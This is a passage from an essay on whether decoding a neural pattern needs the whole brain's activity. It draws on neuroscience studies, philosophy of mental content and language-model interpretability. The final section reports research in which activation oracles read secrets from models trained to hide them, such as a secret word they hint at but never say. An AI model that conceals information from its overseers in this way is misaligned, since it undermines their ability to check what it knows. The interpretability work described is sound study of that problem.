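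In 2025, Kawakita and colleagues tried this kind of matching on people's judgments of colour similarity. They could match groups with typical colour vision to each other without using the colour names, but not to a group of colour-blind people.

### Reading tuning from correlations

Orientation also forms a circle, because a line turned through 180 degrees looks the same. In *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*, Lässig (2026) tested whether these correlations alone reveal which orientation a neuron in mouse visual cortex prefers.

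The main test used recordings from one mouse that watched film clips. Each neuron's response was averaged in each of 120 time bins, and the correlation between two neurons' averages measures how similarly they responded. The decoder receives only a table of these correlations for 512 neurons and estimates each neuron's preferred orientation. It isn't given the film, the responses or any neuron's preference.

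The method still uses labels in training. Lässig split the neurons into two halves, trained the decoder on groups of neurons with known preferences from one half, and tested it on groups from the other. The table gives the mean error for the recorded responses and for a "digital twin", a model that is fitted to the same mouse and removes the noise between trials. An uninformed decoder would be off by 45 degrees on average.

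| Basis for the estimate | Error, recorded responses | Error, digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every neuron | 41.3° | 41.3° |
| Correlations only | 25.4° | 20.2° |
| Each neuron's own responses, aligned with the film | 20.2° | 15.8° |

For the recorded responses, the correlations therefore give about three quarters of the improvement that comes from knowing which part of the film produced each response. The error was 19 degrees for neurons that preferred nearly horizontal or vertical lines, but close to chance for those that preferred diagonals. When the decoder only had to classify a neuron's preference as closer to horizontal or vertical, it was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for always giving the more common answer.

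If the relations had been as symmetrical as the ideal colour circle, the decoder could have recovered the order of the orientations but not which was which. Lässig tested this by averaging the correlations into eight orientation classes and keeping only the symmetrical part of the resulting table. Matching the classes between halves of the data then identified them correctly 11 per cent of the time, no better than chance, but still recovered their order perfectly, up to rotation and reflection.

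The likeliest irregularity is in V1, where neurons that prefer the commonest orientation respond unusually alike. Their correlation with one another was 1.77 times the average for neurons that share some other orientation. Several controls support this explanation:

- With equal numbers of neurons for every orientation, the error was 26.6 degrees, so the decoder wasn't just using the commonest answer.
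- With different parts of the film in training and testing, the error rose to 33.8 degrees. It was 25.3 degrees when both used the same half of the film, so some of what the decoder learned was specific to those scenes. In the digital twin, which allowed a much longer film, changing the scenes made almost no difference.
- In simulated populations with symmetrical relations, the decoder found the order but not the absolute orientations. Adding the extra similarity at one orientation fixed this in all 15 simulations.

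Lässig also tried to remove the irregularity from the real data, but the subtraction used each neuron's true orientation, which leaked the answer to the decoder. The evidence for the explanation therefore comes from the simulations and from ruling out alternatives.

Transfer to new animals is much weaker. In a separate set of 33 mice that had all seen the same 40 gratings, the decoder's error for groups of neurons from a single unfamiliar mouse was 43 degrees, about the same as the best constant guess. When each group mixed neurons from several unfamiliar mice, the error fell to between 35 and 38 degrees. But the tables for these mixed groups include correlations between cells in different brains, which exist only because every mouse saw the same gratings. Lässig attributes the failure within single mice to the small number of cells recorded from each.

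Nobody has yet shown that a decoder can build a useful codebook for a new brain from that brain's internal relations alone. In the most successful test, the decoder had learned from labelled neurons in the same brain. A modest context of 512 neurons from a cubic millimetre of tissue was enough. The experimenter needs the correlations only to build the codebook, not to use it.

### Recognising a neuron by its company

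The relations between neurons can also help identify the type of cell an electrode is recording. NuCLR, which Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns a representation of each neuron from the activity of the population around it. According to Lässig, this representation can be used to identify cell types and brain regions in animals the model wasn't trained on. Like an electrode's location in Posani and colleagues' map, a cell's type and region narrow down its tuning but don't determine it.

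*Neuronal Identity as an Organizational Basis for Analyzing Neural Population Dynamics* (Han, You and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and uses neurons' biological identity to transfer a decoder between animals. Its network assigns neurons to groups according to features such as location, electrical properties and, where available, gene activity. A neuron can belong partly to several groups. The network then decodes from the activity of the groups, so it doesn't need to match individual neurons across animals.

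The decoder was trained on two larval zebrafish, with about 77,000 neurons each, and tested on a third without retraining. It was also tested on new recordings from mouse visual cortex. In both species it decoded behaviour and stimuli better than the methods it was compared with, even when those methods received the same biological features. It needs no behavioural or stimulus labels from the new animal, but it uses that animal's entire recording to work out the features of its neurons before decoding begins.

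## Whether a pattern has a meaning on its own

A codebook lists which patterns go with which contents, but it doesn't explain why a pattern has its content. Philosophers call the property of having content intentionality, which Dennett and Haugeland (1987) define as "aboutness" in *Intentionality*. A belief about icebergs has this property, but an iceberg doesn't.

A pattern can be excellent evidence of something without meaning anything to the animal. Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, mentions a neural code in the locust that carries accurate information about wing position. Replacing this signal with a random one did not disturb the insect's flight. An experimenter could read the wing position from the code, but the locust apparently made no use of it.

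This leaves room for a different version of the whole-cortex claim. Perhaps a local pattern has its meaning only because of the rest of the cortex, even though that meaning can be inferred without the rest. Similarly, a £20 note is worth £20 only because a central bank issued it and millions of people accept it, even though a shopkeeper can read its value from the note alone.

### A belief inserted into a brain

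Dennett's essay is about whether brain scientists could ever read a person's beliefs. He imagines Sam, an art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Either Sam's love for his son keeps him from seeing their faults, or he knows the paintings are bad and helps his son out of loyalty. In the second case he would never admit it, so his behaviour fits both explanations. A scientist might hope to learn how Sam's brain stores the beliefs he admits to, and then use the same code to read the ones he hides.

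Dennett calls this the brain-writing hypothesis because it treats beliefs as something like sentences stored in the brain. The sentences would need a grammar, so that a scientist who had learned part of the code could work out the rest. They would also have to differ physically in ways that instruments could detect, be mostly consistent, and fit what we know of the person's life. Some mechanism in the brain would have to read them and affect what the person does.

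Dennett tests the demand for consistency by imagining a scientist who can rewire Tom's brain as delicately as he likes. The scientist tries to add the false belief "I have an older brother living in Cleveland". When a friend asks Tom whether he has any brothers or sisters, Tom mentions the brother, and the friend asks for his name. Tom may then catch himself and take it back, or he may say that he doesn't know the name, deny all knowledge of the brother, and insist that he is an only child with an older brother. Dennett concludes that the scientist hasn't given Tom a new belief in either case. To do that, the scientist would have to add many other beliefs that fit with it, perhaps indefinitely many.

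Dennett reprinted the essay in *Brainstorms* (1978), where a footnote credits Joan Straumanis with the suggestion that Tom might instead unconsciously invent the missing beliefs to protect the inserted one. In a later talk, *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Dennett imagines that the patient names the brother Alfonso and makes him a taxi driver with a wife and two children. He also accepts holism about belief outright, arguing that beliefs "cohere in large clumps".

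Even a large clump of beliefs is much less than all of them. Tom's belief about his brother requires him to know what a brother is and that Cleveland is a place, but it probably doesn't require his beliefs about salt. The supporting beliefs also don't have to be active when he thinks of his brother. Most of them, like the standing belief that Paris is in France, might leave no trace in a recording of every spike in his cortex. The case is good evidence that a belief depends on a stored background, but not that a decoder needs more of the activity at that moment.

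Dennett also argues that the brain can't store every belief as a separate sentence, because he has endlessly many. He believes, for example, that salt isn't sugar, that it isn't green, and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. The brain must therefore generate most beliefs from a smaller store, which requires information about what follows from what. If that information were also stored as sentences, it would need a generator of its own, so at least some of the brain's information must take another form.

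Dennett is more hopeful about judgments, the thoughts someone has at a particular moment. A person has indefinitely many beliefs but thinks one thought at a time, and a finite mechanism with a grammar could represent any one of those thoughts. Decoders of inner speech are designed to read thoughts of this kind. But a judgment may not reveal the underlying belief. Even if Sam's last thought is that he fathered a great artist, he may be deceiving himself, and Dennett doubts that there must be a fact about what Sam really believes.

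Dennett ends with a row of nine light bulbs, which can form 512 patterns and so can stand for the numbers from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, someone who learns the system can read numbers they have never seen displayed. If the numbers were assigned at random, the bulbs would carry just as much information, but knowing 500 assignments would reveal nothing about the other 12 except which numbers were left. If a brain used a random code like this, an interpreter would have to work out each pattern separately, from its role in the behaviour of the whole system. Dennett thinks the content would be indeterminate if two interpretations fitted the behaviour equally well.

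### From some beliefs to all of them

The strongest form of holism holds that the content of each belief depends on all the person's other beliefs. Willard Quine supplied much of the argument in 1951, when he claimed that beliefs are tested against experience together. If a prediction fails, a person can give up any of several beliefs. Quine also found no sharp line between statements that are true because of what their words mean and those true because of the facts. Donald Davidson added that we can't attribute beliefs one at a time. Someone who believes that a cloud is passing in front of the sun must also have beliefs about the sun and clouds.

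Put together, the argument runs:

1. A belief has its content partly because of its links to other beliefs, such as what would count as evidence for it and what follows from it.
2. No principled line separates the links that fix its content from those that only reflect what the person happens to think.
3. So if any of the links fix its content, all of them do.
4. The links connect each belief, directly or through others, to all the rest.
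5. So the content of each belief depends on all the rest.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked arguments of this kind in *Holism* (1992). They pointed out that depending on some other beliefs doesn't entail depending on all of them. Write B(p) for "the person believes p". Tom's case supports something like

B(p) → there is some q, different from p, such that B(q)

which is much weaker than the claim that p depends on every q. In the same way, nobody can be a sibling unless somebody else is one too, but that takes one other person and not the entire population. Davidson himself said that no particular list of further beliefs is required, only some suitable set.

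Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument. The lack of a sharp line between people who are bald and people who aren't doesn't mean that everyone is bald. Someone who accepts step 2 could also conclude that none of the links fix content, and look for its source elsewhere. The four-step argument for recording the whole cortex makes a similar jump, from the claim that a pattern needs some context to the claim that it needs all of it.

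Strong holism also has the awkward consequences that no two people would share a belief, since no two people agree about everything, and that learning one new fact about salt would slightly change what Tom means by "brother". A holist can reply that people need only have similar contents, not identical ones. This would help a decoder too, because it could ignore beliefs that have little influence on a content and lose little accuracy. But the reply requires a way to measure how similar two contents are.

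### Content as a position among other patterns

The activity of n neurons can be plotted as a point in an n-dimensional space, with one axis for each neuron's firing rate. According to Paul Churchland's *state-space semantics*, the content of a pattern depends on where its point lies relative to the points for other patterns. The pattern for orange, for instance, lies nearer to the one for red than to the one for blue.

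Fodor and Lepore demanded a way to compare two brains. The same position in two spaces means the same thing only if the axes match, but no neuron in one brain has an exact counterpart in another, and the brains may not even have the same number of axes. If Churchland answered that a certain axis represents brightness in both, he would be relying on the notion of content that his theory was meant to explain.

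Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied by comparing the distances between patterns instead of their positions. They trained small artificial networks to classify colours, varying the form of the input and the number of internal units. Within each network, they measured the distance between the patterns for every pair of colours, then correlated these distances across networks. Networks that differed in input and size often had very similar distances, and Churchland took this as an answer to the challenge.

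A small example shows how the comparison works. One brain here has two neurons and the other has three:

| Colour shown | Rates in brain A | Rates in brain B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Orange | (0, 3) | (7, 1, 1) |
| Blue | (4, 0) | (1, 1, 9) |

In brain A, red is 3 units from orange and 4 from blue, and orange is 5 from blue. In brain B, the same distances are 6, 8 and 10. Each is twice as large, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, even though the brains have no axis in common.

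This lets us compare spaces of different sizes. But the experimenter paired up the points by showing both brains the same colours, so part of the match came from outside the two spaces. Suppose a third brain's patterns for the smells of lemon, orange peel and smoke were also 3, 4 and 5 units apart. They would match brain A's colour patterns perfectly, even though they stand for smells. Where the relations are symmetrical, as in an evenly spaced colour circle, the distances don't even determine which point in one brain goes with which point in the other.

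Churchland's theory also requires less context than it seems to. The points surrounding the pattern for red are patterns that the same neurons produce on other occasions, and most of them can't occur at the same time as it. To place a pattern among its neighbours, an experimenter has to learn many of that one population's possible patterns when building the codebook, but doesn't have to record what the rest of the cortex is doing when the pattern occurs.

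### What the rest of the brain does with a pattern

If distances alone can't make a pattern about colours, the way the brain uses the pattern might. Some cells in a frog's visual system respond to small, dark, moving things, and the frog snaps at whatever sets them off. An experimenter who varied only size, darkness and movement would probably label the response "small dark moving thing". On Ruth Millikan's account, it means something closer to "food". The mechanisms that use the response evolved because snapping fed the frog's ancestors, and they fulfil that function only when the thing is edible. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has therefore represented it wrongly, which would be impossible if a pattern meant whatever happened to cause it.

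de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, make a similar point about experiments. They argue that neuroscientists often treat the experimenter as the receiver of a neural signal, when the receiver that matters is the rest of the cortex. Their example is the wire between a temperature gauge and a heater. In an ordinary system, the heater runs while current flows and stops when it doesn't. In another, each pulse of current switches the heater to its opposite state, so the same pulse turns it on if it was off and off if it was on.

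Measuring a single pulse, however precisely, won't show whether it turns the heater on or off. That also requires one bit of context, which is whether the heater was already on. Someone who knew the heater was off at the start could instead count the pulses since then. They wouldn't need to examine the other wires in the house.

Encryption is a more extreme case. If the sender combines each bit of a message with a random key bit and transmits only whether the two agree, an eavesdropper learns nothing about the message, while someone with the key can read all of it. As with the two cells in the earlier example, the content is whether the transmission and the key agree. If a brain worked like this, an experimenter could not decode some of its patterns without knowing the state of the receiver.

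De-Wit and colleagues apply the idea to V1, where many cells fire when an edge appears. This firing is information for the brain only if it affects another area, such as V2 or the motion area MT. Those areas might respond to a cell's firing rate, to the timing of its first spikes, or only to a certain pattern across many cells. A correlation between V1 activity and a button press doesn't show which, because motor cortex probably doesn't receive V1's signals directly. To find the receivers and what they respond to, experimenters have to trace causes from one area to the next. This takes a lot of work, but the results describe the connections of a particular population, and experimenters can add them to the codebook.

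Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise a common inference they call the *decoder's dictum*: if someone can decode information from a pattern, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. Its defenders usually rely on simple linear decoders, which add up weighted inputs much as a neuron might. They argue that if such a decoder can extract the information, other neurons could too.

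But linear decoders can exploit differences that the brain doesn't use. Decoders can read the orientation of a grating from fMRI voxels in V1, although the clusters of cells that prefer each orientation are smaller than the voxels. Researchers have proposed at least three explanations. Voxels may contain slightly unequal samples of the clusters, V1's map of the visual field may be biased, or the edges of the stimulus may produce the difference. So even when researchers know that an area represents orientation, they can't be sure that the decoder relies on that representation.

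In an even clearer example, from an fMRI study cited by Ritchie and colleagues, a decoder identified motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and 65 per cent from MT and its neighbours. Yet most cells in that region encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion. Ranking the areas' sensitivity to motion by decoding accuracy would therefore put them in the wrong order. Poor decoding is also unreliable evidence that information is absent, as the scans of monkeys looking at five men's faces showed.

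Linking a decoder's output to behaviour helps somewhat to show whether the brain uses the decoded information. Ritchie and colleagues describe a shape-recognition experiment in which researchers could decode a shape's category from a higher visual area only on trials that participants got right. Earlier visual areas showed no such difference, which suggests that participants relied on the higher area. Ritchie and colleagues still consider such links insufficient, because the information in an area may only correlate with the information the brain uses.

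Their criticism matters less to someone who only wants a decoder to work. Ritchie and colleagues note that engineers who build brain-controlled devices rarely care whether their methods resemble the brain's. A speech implant that distinguishes B from P through an incidental difference in the recording still produces the right word, as long as the difference is reliable. But its success doesn't show that the brain uses that difference to distinguish the sounds. In the mouse recordings described earlier, for example, the decoder distinguished gratings that the mice could not.

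### When the whole cortex is not enough

Hilary Putnam argued in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (in Gunderson's *Language, mind, and knowledge*, 1975) that even a complete description of a person's brain would not determine what that person means. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, which he abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have been in exactly the same state of mind when they said "water". Putnam concludes that the first man's word nevertheless referred to H₂O and the second man's to XYZ. Human bodies contain water, so the doubles can't be perfect copies, but the example also works with other substances.

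Other philosophers, notably Tyler Burge, extended this view, called *externalism*, from words to thoughts. If X is which liquid the man is thinking about, R is the activity of his entire brain, and both planets are equally likely, then

H(X|R) = 1 bit

and no further electrode can reduce it. Putnam's argument is therefore as bad for the whole-cortex claim as a successful local decoder would be, because it implies that for some contents the whole cortex is too little.

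Some philosophers reply that the doubles share a *narrow content*, roughly "the clear liquid around here that people drink", and that the brain determines this content. They may be right, and narrow content would be enough for most mind reading purposes. The missing information is often easy to get. A decoder's designers can assume that a user on Earth is thinking about H₂O. If two people in different kitchens look at identical mugs and have matching brain activity, a camera in each kitchen shows which mug each person is thinking about.

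Experimenters already rely on the outside world to build a codebook, because the labels come from the pictures or words they present, not from the recording.

### Playing the same spikes back

*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) describes a thought experiment, developed from a story by Arnold Zuboff, that keeps a brain's activity the same while removing its normal causes. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while researchers record every spike in her brain. The researchers then play each neuron's spikes back into the same neuron at the same relative times, using electrodes that override all its other inputs. The neurons that control her finger fire as before, so she presses the button again.

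During this replay, spikes still travel from neuron to neuron but have no effect when they arrive. The researchers can therefore block every synapse without changing any spikes. Next, they cut out the visual cortex, place it elsewhere, and keep replaying its activity. If they keep cutting, they end up with scattered, separate neurons, all still firing on schedule. *Minds and Material Composition* describes a similar case, a "de-integrated brain" whose isolated neurons receive instructions from a computer.

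Gidon and colleagues ask when the participant would stop being conscious of green. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to causes and effects among the neurons, implies that she would lose consciousness as soon as the replay began. Under theories based on the brain's electromagnetic field, she could stay conscious until the surgery. Several other theories, including global workspace theory, do not clearly rule out a scattered brain being conscious.

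The same case can test theories of content. A decoder would output "green" at every stage because it receives the same spikes. Churchland's theory also seems to imply that the content stays the same, as long as the other possible patterns keep their places. By de-Wit and colleagues' standard, however, most of the activity stops being information when the replay begins, because cortical areas no longer affect one another. Millikan's theory is harder to apply. The cells still have the evolutionary history that gave them their function, but during the replay nothing can use their activity to fulfil that function.

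Suppose the researchers now replay the recording at random times, with the light sometimes on and sometimes off. The spikes would then carry no information about the current light in the room, but they would still carry information about the light on the day of the recording, much as a film does about the day it was shot. Gidon and colleagues describe the replayed activity as intrinsically meaningful to the participant because it is an identical copy of earlier activity that was. Anyone who thinks that content depends on use will want an argument that the copy keeps the original's meaning.

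Replaying activity in only a small part of the brain would remove less of a pattern's context. If an experimenter plays recorded spikes into a few hundred cells and leaves the rest of the brain alone, the pattern no longer has its usual causes, but it still reaches the cells that normally receive it. Gidon and colleagues cite a simple example from the squid giant synapse, where replaying a recorded spike in the first cell produced nearly the same response in the second as a natural spike. They also cite work in which researchers used light to reactivate hippocampal cells that had been active while mice learned to fear a place, and the mice showed fear even though they were now somewhere else.

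Those cells had their effect without the mice's usual inputs recreating the frightening place. This is good evidence against the idea that a pattern keeps its role only when the activity that normally feeds it is present. It is much weaker evidence about the role of activity elsewhere, because the receiving areas were working normally and may have contributed a great deal. Experimenters could measure that contribution by replaying one pattern in several circumstances and comparing the effects.

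### Brain-wide events and parts that change their role

Some researchers think a local pattern is the wrong unit in which to look for content. Westlin, Theriault and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the study of brain-behavior relationships by revisiting basic assumptions*, question three assumptions they see behind most brain-imaging studies: that each kind of mental event has its own set of neurons, that this set is the same in all people and situations, and that it works independently of the rest of the brain, the body and the world. They propose that a mental event consists of activity across the whole brain, and that its signals "can only be understood in relation to the rest of the ensemble".

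Part of their evidence is that ordinary studies miss weak responses. In one experiment, people in a scanner distinguished letters from numbers. After 25 trials, about 20 per cent of the voxels in the brain showed a significant increase in signal. After 500 trials, about 72 per cent did, and the figure rose to 96 per cent when the researchers stopped assuming that the response has the same shape everywhere. Other studies found that activity in V1 differed between touch and sound, and even between touches on the index finger and the little finger.

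A response that takes 500 trials to detect gives a decoder little information on a single trial. As a rough guide, suppose a voxel counts as significant when its average response exceeds three standard errors. A voxel that barely passes this threshold after 25 trials has an average response of 0.6 standard deviations per trial, which provides about 0.065 bits of information on whether the person was doing the task. A voxel that barely passes after 500 trials provides about 0.003 bits. If their noise were independent, twenty of the weaker voxels would provide as much information as one of the stronger voxels.

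Westlin and colleagues would correctly reply that signals can be weak individually and strong together. They are also right that a study has to be able to detect such combinations before anyone rules them out. But a map of active voxels doesn't show that the weak voxels add anything once a decoder has the strong ones, or that the meaning of the strong ones depends on what the weak ones are doing.

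They also review evidence that one kind of mental event can go with many brain patterns. For example, brain scans of people watching films that induced anger contained several distinct patterns for that emotion. Like the ten patterns that might all go with seeing a dog, this makes a codebook longer but isn't a reason to think decoding needs more activity context.

In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston accepts that brain areas interact and change their functions with circumstances, but argues that researchers can still study them as parts. He distinguishes two views of what breaking a system into parts requires. On the view he calls *atomism*, each part has a function that researchers can describe with little reference to the rest of the system, and they explain the whole by adding these functions up. He agrees that complex systems refute this view. On the *contextualist* view, a part's function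 may vary with circumstances, but researchers can still describe what it does in each.

According to Burnston, holists show that atomism is false and conclude that researchers can't explain the system by its parts. He calls this inference invalid because contextualism remains an alternative. A place cell that marks the north wall in one room and the door in another is a counterexample to atomism, but its role in each room is clear. Burnston's own examples come from oscillatory multiplexing, in which changes in brain rhythms allow the same network to serve several functions.

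Burnston's argument is about explanation, but it also applies to decoding. Suppose that a local pattern has a fixed meaning within each of K circumstances, and that the rest of the cortex helps only by showing which circumstance applies. The rest of the cortex then adds at most log₂ K bits of information, or 3 bits for eight circumstances. But if every new state of the cortex counted as a new circumstance, K would be astronomical, and contextualism would be no different from holism.

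The disagreement therefore depends partly on how many circumstances matter, which researchers can only find out for particular cells and contents. In the human recordings described earlier, most picture cells responded the same way whichever of five questions the patient had read, so one codebook entry was usually enough for those cells in that task. Burnston shows that context-dependence doesn't rule out such cases, but we can't tell from his argument how common they are.

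### Four things that "represent" can mean

In many of these disputes, people use the word "represent" for different relations. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) distinguish four such relations in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. They write s for the feature a neural response might represent, r for the response, and n for other features, which can include the task.

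*Sensitivity* is the share of the uncertainty about s that the response removes:

I(s;r) / H(s)

*Specificity* is the share of the variation in the response that goes with s:

I(s;r) / H(r)

*Invariance* is high if other features have little effect on the response once s is fixed:

1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

The fourth, *functionality*, is whether the brain uses the response for further processing or behaviour. This depends on what the response causes, so no formula containing only s, n and r can measure it.

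Pohl and colleagues also define a conditional form of sensitivity, I(s;r|n) / H(s|n), which measures how much the response reveals about s to someone who already knows n. It is especially useful for questions about context. Suppose that s is which of two people a patient is thinking about, n is which of two tasks she is doing, and all four combinations are equally likely. Three possible responses then score as follows:

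| What the response does | Sensitivity | Specificity | Invariance | Conditional sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicates the person, 90% right, whatever the task | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Has a different value for each combination of person and task | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Has one value for two of the combinations and another for the rest, so that its meaning reverses with the task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

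Only the last response requires context before a decoder can learn anything about the person from it. The response with four values also changes with the task, but it indicates which task the patient is doing, so a decoder can identify the person from it without context. Evidence that context changes a response is therefore not enough to show that a decoder needs the context.

A high score can also mislead if researchers leave out a relevant feature. Pohl and colleagues imagine a study of how the brain represents the ripeness of apples, using a variety that turns red as it ripens. A response to redness would look like a response to ripeness. If the researchers used a variety that can be ripe while still green, they could hold colour fixed, and the apparent sensitivity to ripeness would disappear. Recording more neurons from people looking at the original apples would not reveal the mistake.

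The decoder's dictum infers functionality from sensitivity, which is not enough evidence for it. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a brain area that picks up activity from a neighbouring area but plays no part in judging ripeness. A decoder could read ripeness from it, perhaps very accurately, but the person would still choose the same apples if the area fell silent. The locust's wing signal seems to have been of this kind.

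Pohl and colleagues restrict their framework mainly to representations of how the world is, was or will be. People can imagine scenes and have goals whatever the state of the world. When someone merely imagines a ripe apple, for example, there is no actual apple whose ripeness could serve as s.

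## Artificial networks, where every activation can be recorded

When a brain decoder fails, the missing information may have been in cells that nobody recorded. Artificial neural networks avoid this problem because researchers can save every number a network computes. They can also run the network again on exactly the same input and change any value to see what happens. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, should therefore be a good place to test whether interpreting one pattern requires the activity of the whole system.

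### Layers, positions and activation vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token, it computes a list of numbers called the *activation vector*, and a series of layers then updates this vector. Early on, the vector represents little more than the token itself. By the last layer, the model can calculate its prediction directly from the vector.

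GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each of which produces a vector of 768 numbers for every token. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 12,000 vectors, and any one of them is less than 0.01% of the activity.

Layers use attention to copy information between positions. In simplified form, position t receives

oₜ = Σ aₜₛ V hₛ, summed over all positions s up to and including t

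where hₛ is the vector at position s, V is a table of learned weights that selects what to copy, and aₜₛ is the share of attention that position t gives to position s. The shares add up to 1. In "Anna put the cup down because she", the position of "she" might give 0.9 of its attention to "Anna", and its vector would then receive mostly information about Anna. Later words never affect the vectors before them.

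For an activation vector, the context "beneath" is activity in earlier layers, and the context "beside" is activity at other positions in the same layer. Only earlier positions can influence the vector, so the relevant context beside it is also temporal context. Attention can add information from the preceding text at each layer, so by the middle layers a vector may already contain much of its context.

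### Two units and three features

A single number in a vector, called a unit, is often as hard to interpret as a neuron with mixed selectivity. One reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has units by giving each feature a direction that several units share.

Suppose two units represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart: whether a text is in French, whether it is about law, and whether it contains computer code.

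| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French, strength 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Law, strength 1 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Code, strength 1 | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| French at 2, law at 1 and code at 1 | 1 | 0 |

If unit 1 is at −0.5, the text could be about law or contain code, and unit 2 shows which. The two units determine the features and their strengths as long as at most two features are present. In the last row, all three are present, and the units have the same values as for French alone. A decoder with a prior that features are rare will choose French alone.

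In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks and found superposition when features were rare enough that they seldom occurred together. The following year, two groups led by Cunningham and Bricken used *sparse autoencoders* to separate features in language models. A sparse autoencoder learns two tables of weights, E and D:

f = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D f

Here h is the activation vector, f lists the strengths of the features, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping the total of f small, which pushes most strengths to zero. The columns of D are the feature directions, and researchers call the set a dictionary.

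In the example, E could contain the three directions. Multiplying E by the activation for a French text then gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), which ReLU turns into (1, 0, 0). For a text with both law and code at strength 1, the result after ReLU is (0, 0.5, 0.5), so the autoencoder finds the right features but halves their strengths.

Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 65,000 features for Qwen3-8B, an open model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. About 80 features were active at a typical position. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that dictionaries can also miss features unpredictably. Someone also has to work out what each feature stands for.

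A dictionary resolves a unit's ambiguity using only the other units in the same vector. The first step of the whole-cortex argument is therefore true of many single units, but it doesn't follow that decoding them requires looking at another layer or position.

### One vector and the whole prompt

In principle, a single vector can be enough to identify everything the model has read. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same vector at their last positions. If s and s′ are the prompts and r gives the last vector, then

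s ≠ s′ implies r(s) ≠ r(s′)

with probability one, for a standard model that starts with random weights and learns by gradient descent.

The proof uses the squared distance between the two vectors, which is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. It isn't zero everywhere, because some setting of the weights always separates the prompts. For example, attention could copy the first token where the prompts differ to the last position. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the measure-zero set with probability one, and training doesn't move them into it. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting vectors.

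Let X be the prompt, R the last vector and C all the other activations. If the result holds, H(X|R) = 0, so

I(X;C|R) = 0

The rest of the network adds no information about the prompt. It also adds none about its own state, since anyone who knows the prompt and the weights can recompute every other activation. This is nearly the opposite of the whole-cortex claim.

To test the theorem, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last vectors of 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, in each of several models and found no two the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and found no match among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

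The theorem treats activations as exact numbers, but computers round them. At 16 bits per number, GPT-2 Small's vector has 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible values. Its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2¹⁵⁹⁹² prompts of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens, so some prompts must share a vector. Nearly all of those prompts are meaningless strings, and the tests suggest that shared vectors are very rare in ordinary text.

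Recovering the prompt from the vector is much harder than proving that the vector determines it. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the vector recorded there, then repeats this at each later position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, but it used the vectors from all 20 positions in one layer.

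With all those vectors, the search takes at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million. Trying every 20-token prompt against the last vector alone would take up to 50,257²⁰ trials, or about 10⁹⁴. A better method might need far fewer, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave that for future work. The vectors from the other positions add no information about the prompt, but they make it much easier to recover.

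*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical standard, essentially counting a model as invertible only if someone can find a working inverse. By that standard, researchers have recovered short prompts from the vectors at all positions, but exact recovery from the last vector alone remains unproven.

A simple decoder can also miss information that a slightly more complex one could find. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, can fail to detect whether two features agree, like the linear decoder of coloured shapes.

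### Asking a second model what a vector holds

An *activation oracle* is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about activation vectors, usually from another version of the same model. The question includes placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, the software adds a recorded vector v to the oracle's own vector h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. These were questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after the recorded positions.

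They then tested the oracles on models that had learned to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used activations. In another test, the prompt contained only a fictional person's name, and the oracle had to give facts the model had learned about that person in training. It answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time for open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. These facts were stored in the connections, like the standing belief that Paris is in France, and the name seems to have caused the activity to represent some of them.

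In every secret-keeping and fictional-person test except the secret-word test, supplying the vectors from the whole prompt worked better than supplying just one. In the secret-word test, one vector from the start of the assistant's turn worked better, so extra context can evidently make an imperfect decoder less accurate. For an oracle trained only on hidden instructions, switching from the whole prompt to that one vector raised accuracy from 4.4 to 21.6 per cent.

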